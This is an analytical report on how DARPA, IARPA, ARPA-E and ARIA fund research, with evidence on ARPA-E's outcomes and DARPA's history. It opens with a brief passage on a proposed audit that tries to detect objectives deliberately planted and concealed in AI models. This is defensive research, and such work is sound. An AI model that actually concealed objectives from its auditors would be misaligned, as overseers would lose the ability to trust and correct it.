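The proposal can still pass if the program manager claims no more than the exams can measure. DARPA's vehicle software program, HACMS, promised protection only against a specified kind of attack. An auditing program could likewise promise to find at least 80 per cent of the objectives that an independent team plants and conceals by stated methods, with false alarms on no more than 12 per cent of clean models. Achieving this would be a real advance on current audits, and outsiders could check the result. But the program would not be promising aligned AI, and its manager would have to keep reminding customers of that.

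### Does the catechism penalise exploratory research?

Some of ARPA's best-known work began with much looser plans. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office in the early 1960s, aimed to find and support bright people interested in the field, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. He encouraged them to visit one another and gathered them at computer society meetings, where they talked late into the night. In Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum describes how ARPA recruited him in 1964 to work on a time-sharing system at Berkeley. A year later he moved to Stanford, where ARPA funded his AI research. ARPA's computing office later created the ARPANET.

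Critics of the catechism can argue that it would have stopped this work. A plan to bring clever people together and see what they do with computers has no final exam. Researchers who can't yet say what they will find must either not apply or promise something smaller and measurable. On this view, the vague AI proposals that annoyed Heilmeier came from a way of funding research that had already succeeded.

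But the work of the 1960s had clearer aims than that suggests. A time-sharing system lets many people use one computer at once, and anyone can check whether it does. Licklider's office could probably have answered most of the eight questions about time-sharing, even if nobody there could have predicted the internet. We also can't tell from the famous successes how much money went to bright people who produced little. An agency can keep the full catechism for full programs and explore early ideas with small grants, as DARPA does with its seedlings. ARPA-H also asks what people could still learn if a program misses its goal, which leaves some room for useful failures.

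The objection is stronger in alignment than in most engineering, because researchers still disagree about what it means for a model to have an objective. A theorist working on that question can't offer a detection rate, but the auditing program depends on the answer, because someone has to decide what to plant in the test models. A funder that applied the catechism to every proposal might get better at finding the faults it had already thought of, but never fund research into what else to look for.

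It is unclear how many alignment funders face this choice. DARPA says that innovative research organisations around the world use the questions, but it doesn't name any. The auditing studies are research papers, not funding proposals, so they don't show what their funders asked.

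## How do IARPA, ARPA-E and ARIA differ from DARPA?

IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), ARPA-E (the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy) and ARIA all put one expert in charge of each program, as DARPA does. They differ from DARPA and from one another in who is expected to use the results, who checks them and how much control politicians have.

| | DARPA | IARPA | ARPA-E | ARIA |
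|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department of Defense | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Department of Energy | Independent public body; sponsor is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Legal powers | Other transactions; direct hiring | Funds research; does not deploy technology | Other transactions; prizes; hiring outside civil service rules | Grants, loans, equity and prizes; exempt from some transparency and procurement rules |
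| Budget | $4.322 billion (2026) | Classified | $350 million (2026) | At least £1 billion (2025–2029) |
| Program manager's term | 3–5 years | Limited; programs typically last 3–5 years | Up to 3 years, renewable | Left to ARIA |
| Who selects projects | Program manager, with superiors' approval | Program manager runs the procurement | Program director | Programme Director |
| Who tests results | Varies; a red team in HACMS | Independent evaluators | Program director, against technical and commercial milestones | Programme Director, who can stop or redirect projects |
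| Expected users | Armed services, other agencies, companies | Intelligence agencies | Companies and investors | Industry, government or investors |

### ARPA-E and its missing buyer

Congress authorised ARPA-E in August 2007 but gave it no money for 2008, and the Bush administration requested none for 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy*. The agency held its first open call for proposals in 2009. ARPA-E's statute, *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, writes into law much of what DARPA does by custom. Program directors set the goals of their programs, choose projects on merit and recommend which ones to end. The agency's director can hire up to 120 specialists outside the civil service rules, although the Department of Energy expects a total staff of 63, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

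The armed services can buy what DARPA develops, but the Department of Energy has little use for most of the technology that ARPA-E funds, so private companies have to adopt it, often with investors' money. ARPA-E therefore employs technology-to-market advisers, who visit performers alongside the program directors and help them find a way to commercialize their work. The law reserves at least 5 per cent of the agency's money for technology transfer and outreach. It also requires the director to look for federal purchasing programs that could demonstrate the technology, so Congress evidently hoped that the government would be the first customer for some of it.

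ARPA-E applicants must show that they have made a proper attempt to raise private money, or that their project isn't commercially viable on its own. Yet programs last about three years, and by the end the same project has to interest investors. ARPA-E's director argued in April 2026 that venture capitalists pay companies to build products, not to solve the scientific problems that come first. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026), the agency says its fusion projects have attracted more than $1.5 billion in private funding, but this figure doesn't show how much investors would have spent anyway. Three years is evidently too short for some technologies. In 2019 ARPA-E began SCALEUP, which gives more money to past projects that have worked on a small scale but that investors still consider unproven.

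ARPA-E also departs from DARPA's usual method by inviting proposals every three years from all areas of energy technology, including ideas that fit none of its existing programs. In these rounds researchers propose the direction, as they would at the National Science Foundation, but ARPA-E still uses milestones and can stop the work.

The agency's budget fell from $460 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the administration has requested $200.3 million for 2027. Funding for staff and running costs would stay at $40 million but would rise from 11 to 20 per cent of the budget.

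### IARPA and independent testing

IARPA, like DARPA, has customers. It belongs to the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, and IARPA's *About Us* says it has no operational role and passes its results to those agencies. According to Trajectory's *Quantum Leaps*, an agency that requests a program offers advice before it begins, sends representatives to its advisory team and supplies a plan for using the result. As IARPA's director, Jason Matheny often visited the agencies to ask for their five biggest technology problems.

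IARPA differs from DARPA mainly in how much it spends on measurement. Its program managers write the test criteria when they design a program, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Matheny said that a quarter of the budget went to test and evaluation, and that the agency decided every six months whether to keep funding each contract. This testing is expensive, but a program manager who relies on performers' own reports may hear only good news, as Jackel found at DARPA.

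Outsiders can't check whether IARPA still spends this much. Defense Daily notes that its budget is classified, though most of its research is not. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives only a total of $81.9 billion for the whole program.

The agency's priorities may also have changed. Matheny wanted 50 per cent of IARPA's results to reach users, down from about 70 per cent, because he thought a higher rate suggested that the problems were too easy. IARPA (2026) has since announced five AI programs under a framework meant to speed up delivery, and its current director wants it to be the intelligence agencies' "front door" for new technology. Promising quick delivery will make it harder for IARPA to aim for a 50 per cent failure rate.

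### The forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE) is an example of a measured competition. It aimed to improve forecasts of world events by combining many people's judgments. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five lead contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley's team was called the Good Judgment Project.

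Each team built its own forecasting platform and recruited its own forecasters, but all had to answer the same questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains. There were about 100 a year, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil and changes of leadership in Russia. The teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator. They competed against each other and against a control group, whose forecast was the plain average of its members' answers.

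The evaluator used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a team gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the score is:

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

A forecast of 90 per cent would have scored 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, the 70 per cent forecast scores 0.49 and the 90 per cent forecast 0.81. Raising forecasts from 70 to 90 per cent therefore improves a team's average score only if such events happen more than 80 per cent of the time, so sounding more confident isn't enough.

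IARPA set yearly targets and aimed, over the whole program, to beat the best existing forecasts by more than 50 per cent. After two years the Good Judgment Project was about 70 per cent better than the control group, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study. Its improvement was larger than that of the other four teams combined, and IARPA then continued with Good Judgment alone. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Good Judgment's best algorithms gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts.

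The meaning of "70 per cent better" is less clear. If it means that the average Brier score was 70 per cent lower, then a control group score of 0.20 would imply 0.06 for Good Judgment. The online post *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* asks for each team's yearly scores and the identity of the control group, and calls the details "oddly elusive". IARPA emphasises measurement, so it should have made these details easy to find.

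The tournament was fair in that all five teams faced the same questions and none could influence the answers, which mostly arrived within months. But it compared whole teams, so the final scores don't show how much each difference between them contributed to the result. Four of the five struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters, who each needed to spend about an hour a week forecasting. Good Judgment had plenty, and about 60 per cent of them had graduate degrees. It also gave more weight to forecasters with good records, made some of the combined forecasts more extreme (turning 70 per cent into 90, for instance), and taught a one-hour online class that improved individual accuracy by about 10 per cent.

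Dropping the losing teams saved money but removed any chance for their methods to do better with more forecasters. DARPA avoided this choice in HACMS by setting its teams against hackers. Winning the tournament also didn't guarantee Good Judgment any users. According to the case study, potential customers resisted because intelligence analysts seldom think in numbers and may not want their forecasts scored.

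### ARIA's distance from ministers

DARPA and ARPA-E sit inside government departments, while ARIA is a separate corporation that Parliament created by an Act in February 2022. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) set out the limits on the powers of the responsible minister, the Secretary of State. The minister appointed the first chief executive, but ARIA's chair appoints later ones, and the minister can block an appointment only on grounds of national security. The minister can also order ARIA to stop an activity or a partnership on those grounds. No minister can dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act, and then only with Parliament's approval.

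The Act also states that ARIA may give particular weight to the benefits of research with a high risk of failure. DARPA's tolerance of failure depends largely on its directors and on Congress's patience, whereas ARIA's officials can cite the Act. The Act doesn't protect their budget, however. The Secretary of State funds ARIA and can attach conditions, so a hostile government could keep the agency open but give it very little to spend. So far ministers have funded it generously. They planned about £800 million for the first five years and later promised at least £1 billion for 2025–2029, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*.

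The most disputed parts of the Act were ARIA's exemptions from the usual rules on public procurement and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a public body. The government argued that freedom of information requests were not the right way to scrutinise an agency with so few staff. One member of the House of Lords replied that the exemption would "engender mistrust", as Research Professional News' *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust* (2021) reports. Another, Viscount Stansgate, quoted in the House a briefing to peers in which the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, strongly favoured allowing requests, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The association, which represents newspapers, was also lobbying for ARIA to be subject to requests.

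UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved on Report* sets out amendments that three peers proposed to remove both exemptions, but the amendments failed. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expected the exemptions to make ARIA more nimble than existing public funders. A regulator's ruling later forced the government to release its internal discussions of the policy. According to openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022), experts said these discussions confirmed how weak the government's case was, but openDemocracy had requested the documents and was not a neutral source.

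DARPA is subject to freedom of information law, as Unlock Democracy's *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* points out, so an ARPA doesn't need a general exemption from it. Having fewer people than DARPA to handle requests is a weak reason to exempt ARIA, because ARPA-E has only 63 staff, compared with ARIA's 86, and its law protects only particular kinds of information from disclosure, such as performers' business plans, outside investment and licensing revenue. Parliament could have copied that. The case for the procurement exemption is stronger, because Congress let DARPA use other transactions for much the same reason.

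ARIA still faces some scrutiny. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament, examines its accounts. ARIA must also answer requests for environmental information, and *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 ("EIR") Request* (2025) is its response to one about biodiversity. It holds competitions for some contracts. A list of planned purchases from ARIA (2026) includes an £8.3 million competition to find partners for a neurotechnology programme, as well as a direct award of £35,000 for transcription software. But members of the public have no general right to ask why ARIA funded one team and rejected another, which matters more when a single expert makes the choice.

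### Opportunity spaces, seeds and programmes

ARIA's Programme Directors first define an "opportunity space", an area of research that they consider important and neglected. Within it they can fund "seeds" of up to £500,000 for individual teams, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. They also design larger programmes that last several years, such as Safeguarded AI, which belongs to a space called Mathematics for Safe AI. A seed can lead to a new programme, as DARPA's seedlings do, or continue as a separate project.

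ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that the agency had 15 programmes and had committed more than £500 million by March 2026. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, became its chief executive in February 2026. Like ARPA-E, ARIA has difficulty finding users, because no department is obliged to adopt what it produces. It generally keeps no intellectual property rights and takes no shares in the companies that researchers form to sell their results, although the Act allows it to invest. It pays outside organisations, called Activation Partners, to help with tasks such as training people and starting companies, and in 2026 it was recruiting a Chief Translation Officer.

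An opportunity space can also hold more than one programme. In 2025 a director from ARIA's second cohort expanded an existing space, and another space, on brain interfaces, gained a second programme. A space lets ARIA continue a line of research under a new director, but ARIA has operated for only three years, and few of its spaces have had to continue without the person who defined them.

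## What have evaluations of ARPA-E found?

ARPA-E is the easiest of these agencies to study because it kept unusually useful records in its early years. It asked outside experts to score every full proposal but didn't require its program directors to follow the scores, so researchers can use them to work out which projects a conventional funder would probably have chosen. It also recorded each project's milestones, budget changes and results, and published a list of some of the applicants it had turned down. Researchers can also compare ARPA-E with the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic research, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds applied research.

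Evaluators have used these records to test three claims that people often conflate: that ARPA-E's projects produce more than other energy research, that the program directors' freedom is the reason, and that the technologies reach the market.

Much of the statistical work comes from Anna Goldstein, who analysed ARPA-E's results for the National Academies and then wrote further studies with co-authors. One co-author, Michael Kearney, is an investor at a firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded. Because the studies share an author and much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be, though none of this makes the results wrong.

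### Papers and patents

Congress required an early assessment of the agency, which the National Academies published as *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). For that assessment, Goldstein compared ARPA-E's awards with those of the two neighbouring offices, excluding projects led by national laboratories.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
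| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

The first row overstates ARPA-E's publication record relative to the Office of Science, because ARPA-E's awards were larger and slightly longer. After Goldstein adjusted for each award's size, length, year and type of recipient, the two offices published at the same rate, though ARPA-E still published more than EERE. ARPA-E's lead in patents is harder to explain by such differences. An ARPA-E award had about three times the odds of producing a patent that an EERE award had, and ARPA-E's patents were more likely to be cited by later ones. But the three offices have different jobs, and the Office of Science isn't mainly trying to produce inventions, so outperforming it on patents is not a major achievement.

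The National Academies committee concluded that ARPA-E was making progress and showed no signs of failing. The verdict was cautious because the committee had only about three years of completed projects to assess. It thought such an early assessment could reach a strong conclusion only about an agency in an extreme situation, such as one doing very badly. The committee didn't weigh benefits against costs because it considered that impossible with the available data. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at agencies of this kind.

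In *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) studied how often a single award led to both a paper and a patent, using nearly 4,000 Department of Energy awards from 2010 to 2015. They suspected that much energy research is neither purely basic nor purely applied, and does better with a funder that ignores the distinction. In their working paper, they reported that the odds of producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E awards as for similar awards from the rest of the department.

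ITIF (2018), a think tank, reported this as "five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Multiplying the odds by five raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 83 per cent. The error matters little here because the outcome is rare. If 13 per cent of ARPA-E's awards produced both, the odds would be 13 to 87. A fifth of those odds is a probability of about 2.9 per cent, so ARPA-E's awards would be about four and a half times as likely to produce both. The larger weakness is that the study compares whole funders, which differ in their applicants, aims and management as well as in how they choose projects.

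Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, using data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. ARPA-E had funded 25 of them in 2010. The rest were applicants that ARPA-E had rejected that year, companies with EERE money, and companies that had neither applied to ARPA-E nor received EERE money. From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The comparison adjusted for each company's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

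Neither the rejected applicants nor the companies with EERE money had any such advantage. The advantage therefore probably didn't arise just because inventive companies apply to ARPA-E, or because any government grant would have had the same effect. The comparison doesn't show whether ARPA-E made its companies more inventive or picked companies that were about to be inventive anyway.

### Selection bias

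Selection bias arises when a funder's choices make its money look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 start-ups apply for grants, of which 30 are strong and 70 are weak. Whether or not they get a grant, 80 per cent of the strong companies and 20 per cent of the weak ones will obtain a patent. The funder can partly tell the difference, so it gives its 20 grants to 15 strong companies and 5 weak ones.

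| | Strong | Weak | Companies with a patent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 15 | 5 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 65% |
| Rejected | 15 | 65 | 12 + 13 = 25 | 31% |

The funded companies obtain patents at twice the rate of the rejected ones, yet the grants have done nothing.

ARPA-E's start-ups had a head start. Before 2010, 56 per cent had filed a patent and 56 per cent had raised venture capital, compared with 38 and 18 per cent of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues controlled for both, which removes the bias due to these differences. But program directors also read the proposals, the experts' comments and the applicants' replies, so they may have seen promise that isn't reflected in a company's past patents.

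Selection can also hide a benefit. ARPA-E looks for risky projects, and if risky companies fail more often, a grant that helps them might only raise their success rate to that of safer companies. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on what program directors look for.

### Do program directors choose better than reviewers?

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. Usually two to four outside reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, scientific merit, team and management plan. The program director then recommended which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agreed.

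Goldstein and Kearney ranked each program's proposals by average reviewer score to see what a panel would have funded. A program on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine. A funder that followed the scores would have taken the top nine, so Goldstein and Kearney called any funded proposal ranked below ninth "promoted". Of 165 completed projects from all the programs they studied, 55 per cent were promoted. If program directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores, the figure would have been nearer 69 per cent, the share of all proposals that ARPA-E rejected. The directors gave some weight to the reviewers' opinions, or shared them, but often funded lower-scoring proposals over higher-scoring ones.

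Among proposals with the same average score, program directors tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers. A high top score made funding more likely, while a low bottom score made little difference, so a proposal scored 5, 3 and 1 had a better chance than one scored 3, 3 and 3. A panel seeking consensus would prefer the second proposal. Program directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the scores. This finding is less certain, because they tested fifteen words and only 2 per cent of reviews used this one.

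The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application, and 3.1 points more likely to attract further funding or show some other sign of commercial progress. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 165 projects are too few to show that the two groups were equal. For patent applications, the data are consistent with anything from a deficit of about 20 points to an advantage of about 25. Projects with an especially harsh critic were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though this was one of only two significant results in fifteen comparisons.

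Program directors may have recognised good ideas that reviewers undervalued. Or the scores may be poor predictors of which projects will produce papers and patents, in which case choosing low-scoring proposals at random might have worked equally well. Goldstein and Kearney could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no data on what became of the high-scoring proposals that program directors rejected.

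The National Academies committee, which drew on an earlier version of this analysis, overstated the case when it cited "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices had the potential to turn out at least as well as those of a less flexible process. Nobody had observed the projects that such a process would have added. The 2024 paper is more careful, but it is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its records of completed projects stop at the end of 2015.

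### Changing and ending projects

Program directors also manage projects after choosing them, so even a proven benefit from ARPA-E's methods might come entirely from that management. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study how staff managed projects. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff had shortened or cut back produced less in the short term than other projects of about the same final size, so their reduced size can't explain the lower output.

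This suggests that staff were cutting weaker projects, as managers with milestones should. It doesn't show what those projects would have produced if staff had left them alone, or whether the money did more good elsewhere. Even under active management, the average project grew. The 165 completed projects in the later paper by Goldstein and Kearney were planned to last an average of 2.2 years but lasted 2.7, and the average award rose from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

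The National Academies committee looked closely at one program, SWITCHES, which sought better materials for the semiconductors that control electric power. Its program director and staff were in contact with each project at least ten times a year, and ARPA-E canceled two of the 14 projects within two years. The committee admired the management but worried that few large manufacturers were taking part, because the devices would eventually need a manufacturer.

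### Do the technologies reach the market?

Goldstein and colleagues followed the same start-ups to see how much venture capital they raised by 2017, whether they were acquired or went public, and whether they survived until 2019. ARPA-E's companies did not differ significantly from similar clean-technology companies on any of these measures. After 2010, 52 per cent of ARPA-E's companies raised venture capital, compared with 40 per cent of those with no link to ARPA-E or EERE, but the gap was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the companies' earlier records.

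The study included only 25 ARPA-E companies, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Its estimate for venture capital ranges from 30 per cent less than similar companies to five times as much. The researchers concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the gap between a working demonstration and the money or customer needed to put it to use.

The rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar companies that had not applied, and fewer of them survived. One explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies with risky, expensive plans, and that its awards helped the winners catch up with other companies. Another is that program directors avoided companies that were likely to struggle anyway. The rejected applicants in the comparison may also be unusual. They came from a list of encouraged but unfunded applicants, which covered only 18 per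 cent of the rejected applications. Applicants on the list had agreed to publicise their technology to make connections, which companies with plenty of investors had less reason to do.

ARPA-E objected that the study ignored start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. This is a serious omission, since the National Academies found that all 20 companies formed after ARPA-E funding had come from universities. But adding them would bias the comparison with ordinary start-ups in ARPA-E's favour, because a university team usually starts a company only when its research has gone well.

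ITIF, which wanted other parts of the Department of Energy to adopt elements of the ARPA-E model, reached different conclusions about the agency's success depending on whether it looked at fundraising or commercialization. In 2017, ITIF reported that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. But ITIF (2021) wrote that the agency had had "limited success" in helping inventions grow into products on a commercial scale, and that a typical award of $3 million to $4 million was too small for that purpose.

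Academic teams told the National Academies committee that ARPA-E's commercial advice was valuable, while companies with their own marketing staff found it less valuable. The committee recommended that ARPA-E track its performers for at least ten years after their funding ends to find out which technologies come into use.

### The case for ARPA-E and the case against it

A supporter can argue that ARPA-E funded work that private investors would have refused. Goldstein and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. In it, investment firms said they generally avoid projects based on unproven technologies. One company said its management wanted a return of at least 20 per cent a year. If ARPA-E's start-ups did riskier research than their peers, invented more and survived as often, the agency spent its money well. Even if it only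 picked companies that were already inventive, that would be useful, since experts and venture capitalists struggle to predict which research will succeed. A few very successful technologies could also repay the cost of all the failures, so average results may understate the agency's value.

Patent counts may partly reflect pressure to file, since ARPA-E celebrates patents and its program directors can change or end an award. The 25 start-ups date from the agency's first year of awards, when economic stimulus money was funding energy research, and nine of them worked on energy storage. Later groups may have done better or worse. The possibility of a few great successes could be used to defend almost any portfolio until someone can point to them.

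Doubts about ARPA-E are better supported for sales than for inventions. The companies still had a patent advantage when Goldstein and colleagues weighted patents by later citations, so they were probably not filing patents just to please a program director. The evidence for the directors' own judgment is weaker than the evidence for the agency as a whole, because it comes from comparing projects the directors had already chosen.

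ARPA-E could test that judgment by funding a random sample of the high-scoring proposals that its program directors reject. Thirty such projects would cost about $71 million at the average award in Goldstein and Kearney's data, or a fifth of the agency's 2026 budget. A sample of that size could detect only a large difference, and even a clear result might not apply to other agencies. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Goldstein said there was no evidence that the model would work well for funding science and technology in general, because ARPA agencies are built around a mission.

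## How strong is the evidence that DARPA, IARPA and ARIA work?

The case for DARPA is mostly historical. Its admirers start from the ARPANET, stealth aircraft and other famous results, and ask what the agency did to produce them. Richard Van Atta took this approach in an essay for DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary volume, which Defense Media Network republished. He credited the agency's mission, organisation, links to other bodies and "political design". The results are real, but we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many programs failed. Two agencies could each list 20 famous results, but if one had run 50 programs and the other 2,000, their success rates would be 40 per cent and 1 per cent.

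### What the official histories could trace

Around 1990 DARPA paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Defense Department, to write a three-volume history of its accomplishments. Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman (1991) covered 21 projects in *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II*, picking ones that had produced important results and left enough records to study. One of these, PRESS, measured what happens when long-range missiles re-enter the atmosphere. Three radars that came out of it were still in use at an Army test site in the Pacific in 1991. Tracing a project's results in this way gives good evidence that the particular project mattered.

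Van Atta and colleagues said they dropped some recent projects from their histories because the available accounts still reflected "current arguments, program justifications, and personal feelings", and others because they were highly classified. They also dropped most of the new materials they had planned to cover. DARPA had a reputation for great influence in that field, but so many organisations contribute to a new material that its share was hard to isolate. They added two cases instead in which DARPA's role was unusually clear and its impact large. The histories may therefore understate DARPA's influence in some fields, while making its typical project look better than it was.

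A sample of successes also can't show what caused them. The history gives seven reasons for the success of SIMNET, a network of simulators in which tank crews could train together. They include realistic objectives, feasible technology, DARPA's tolerance of risk and resourceful people, but failed programs may have had all seven too. The sample of 21 projects is also small for an agency of DARPA's size. DARPA had about 250 programs in 2016, each lasting three to five years, and at that rate it would start 21 programs every three to five months.

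### Do the early successes support today's methods?

The ARPANET, DARPA's most famous success, came from an office that worked quite differently from the agency others now copy. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, describes how the computing office of the 1960s gave large block grants to a few universities, which could spend any leftover money on their own interests. The office's directors supplied most of the vision, and many program managers carried out someone else's. An engineer at BBN, the company that built the ARPANET, recalled that it didn't have to file monthly spending reports or justify each decision by its cost. The network was running nine months after BBN won the contract. The ARPANET is therefore good evidence for letting experts choose capable people and trust them, but not for milestones and close supervision.

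In *A Case Study on DARPA*, the economist Yerger (2024) argues that the freedom of those years didn't last. He set out to test whether DARPA's autonomy, small size and limited terms make it a good model for governments that want to direct innovation. He relies mainly on economic theory, which he checks against earlier studies.

Yerger finds that DARPA's autonomy is unstable. Congress used to authorise its money in a lump sum but came to demand an annual budget for each program, and DARPA's directors now change with presidential administrations. Small size is also a weakness, because a director under political pressure can redirect the whole agency when no bureaucracy stands in the way. It also leaves each program dependent on one expert, with nobody in the same job who might notice a mistake. He doubts that DARPA can keep attracting the people it needs for limited terms. He cites an estimate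 by Ben Reinhardt, who has written at length about the agency, that large technology companies pay experienced engineers at least twice what DARPA does. In the 1960s the gap was about 20 per cent.

Yerger's most striking evidence is another calculation by Reinhardt, who took DARPA's own timeline of its accomplishments, picked out the exceptional ones, and found that over 70 per cent dated from before 1972, a period when Congress and the Pentagon supervised the agency less. If the timeline runs from 1958 to 2020, DARPA produced about eight times as many exceptional results a year before 1972 as after. But the early projects have had decades longer to become famous, and computing was then a young field in which a funder could have an enormous effect. The count also depends on Reinhardt's judgment of what is exceptional. Yerger warns that the correlation does not prove that autonomy caused the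 success, and suggests that the urgency of the Cold War may have mattered.

The early agency's freedom also protected bad work. Project AGILE, which supported combat operations in Vietnam, included mismanaged weapons research and the use of chemical agents. It lasted more than a decade because its secrecy shielded it from scrutiny. William Godel, who ran it, was convicted of embezzlement. Accounts of the ARPA model seldom mention AGILE, but any assessment of what autonomy produced should include it.

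Yerger concludes that DARPA is valuable to national defence but isn't a model that governments can sustain or apply on a large scale. He makes a good case that political pressure changed the agency. He has less evidence that the changes made it worse, and he had to rely on the studies of ARPA-E for data on how program managers use their freedom.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA's Strategic Computing program is a useful counterexample because it was a deliberate attempt at artificial intelligence, lasting ten years and costing about $1 billion, by the office that had created the ARPANET. DARPA wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that progress in each would help the others and eventually produce machines that could assist people or act on their own.

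Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop the technology and let people find uses for it. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, nobody thought Washington would pay for this, so DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, helped build the pitch to Congress around three military systems: a computer assistant for Air Force pilots, software to help the Navy manage battles, and a robotic vehicle for the Army.

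The vehicle project went badly. The Army had shown little interest, but DARPA's staff believed the Army would want the vehicle after seeing it work. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, pressed DARPA to define intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as it could, according to Gilliam. Many of the university researchers wrote vision software that interested them as scientists but often failed when installed in a vehicle. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta at the end of the first phase, and the work continued mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, where one institute did both the research and the engineering.

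This was a failure of the original project, though its division into phases gave DARPA a point at which to stop, as intended. The manager of the pilot's assistant program thought it was making solid technical progress until pressure for a mature prototype forced it to settle for a less intelligent system.

DARPA supported the Connection Machine, a computer with a very large number of processors working in parallel. Van Atta and colleagues cited it in their 1991 history as an example of DARPA's influence on computing, but they might have chosen a different example if they had written a few years later. The computer's maker, Thinking Machines, later went bankrupt, having sold 90 per cent of its massively parallel computers to federal agencies or defence contractors.

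In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), John Alic reviewed the main history of the program and found its account of DARPA's management "unsettling". The program's goals kept changing, and DARPA tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the program was absorbed into a larger federal effort to build supercomputers and networks for numerical calculation, which had little to do with machine intelligence. Alic could find few civilian products that came from the program.

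Roland and Shiman (2002) recount in *Strategic Computing*, the book he was reviewing, that DARPA commissioned them to write it, argued with their university over who would control the findings, and later withdrew its support. Howard Frank, who ran the responsible office by then, thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, though they doubted that anyone was hiding much. They found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees.

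Roland and Shiman don't give a simple verdict on the program. Even its veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, although most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. Roland writes that he reached his own conclusions but wanted readers to be able to judge for themselves. This frustrated Alic, who was unsure what to make of the program after more than 300 pages. He also complained that the book doesn't compare the program's budget with what DARPA and other agencies were already spending on similar work, so readers can't tell how much difference the extra money made.

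Alic thought it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because it combined research and development with several aims that had to change as researchers learned more, and because military technology takes 15 or 20 years to reach the field. This is a reasonable defence, but almost no program would count as a failure if it could revise its goals and take credit for any later benefit. Strategic Computing fell well short of the plan that Cooper took to Congress, at least on the vehicle.

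### How contracting law changed the job

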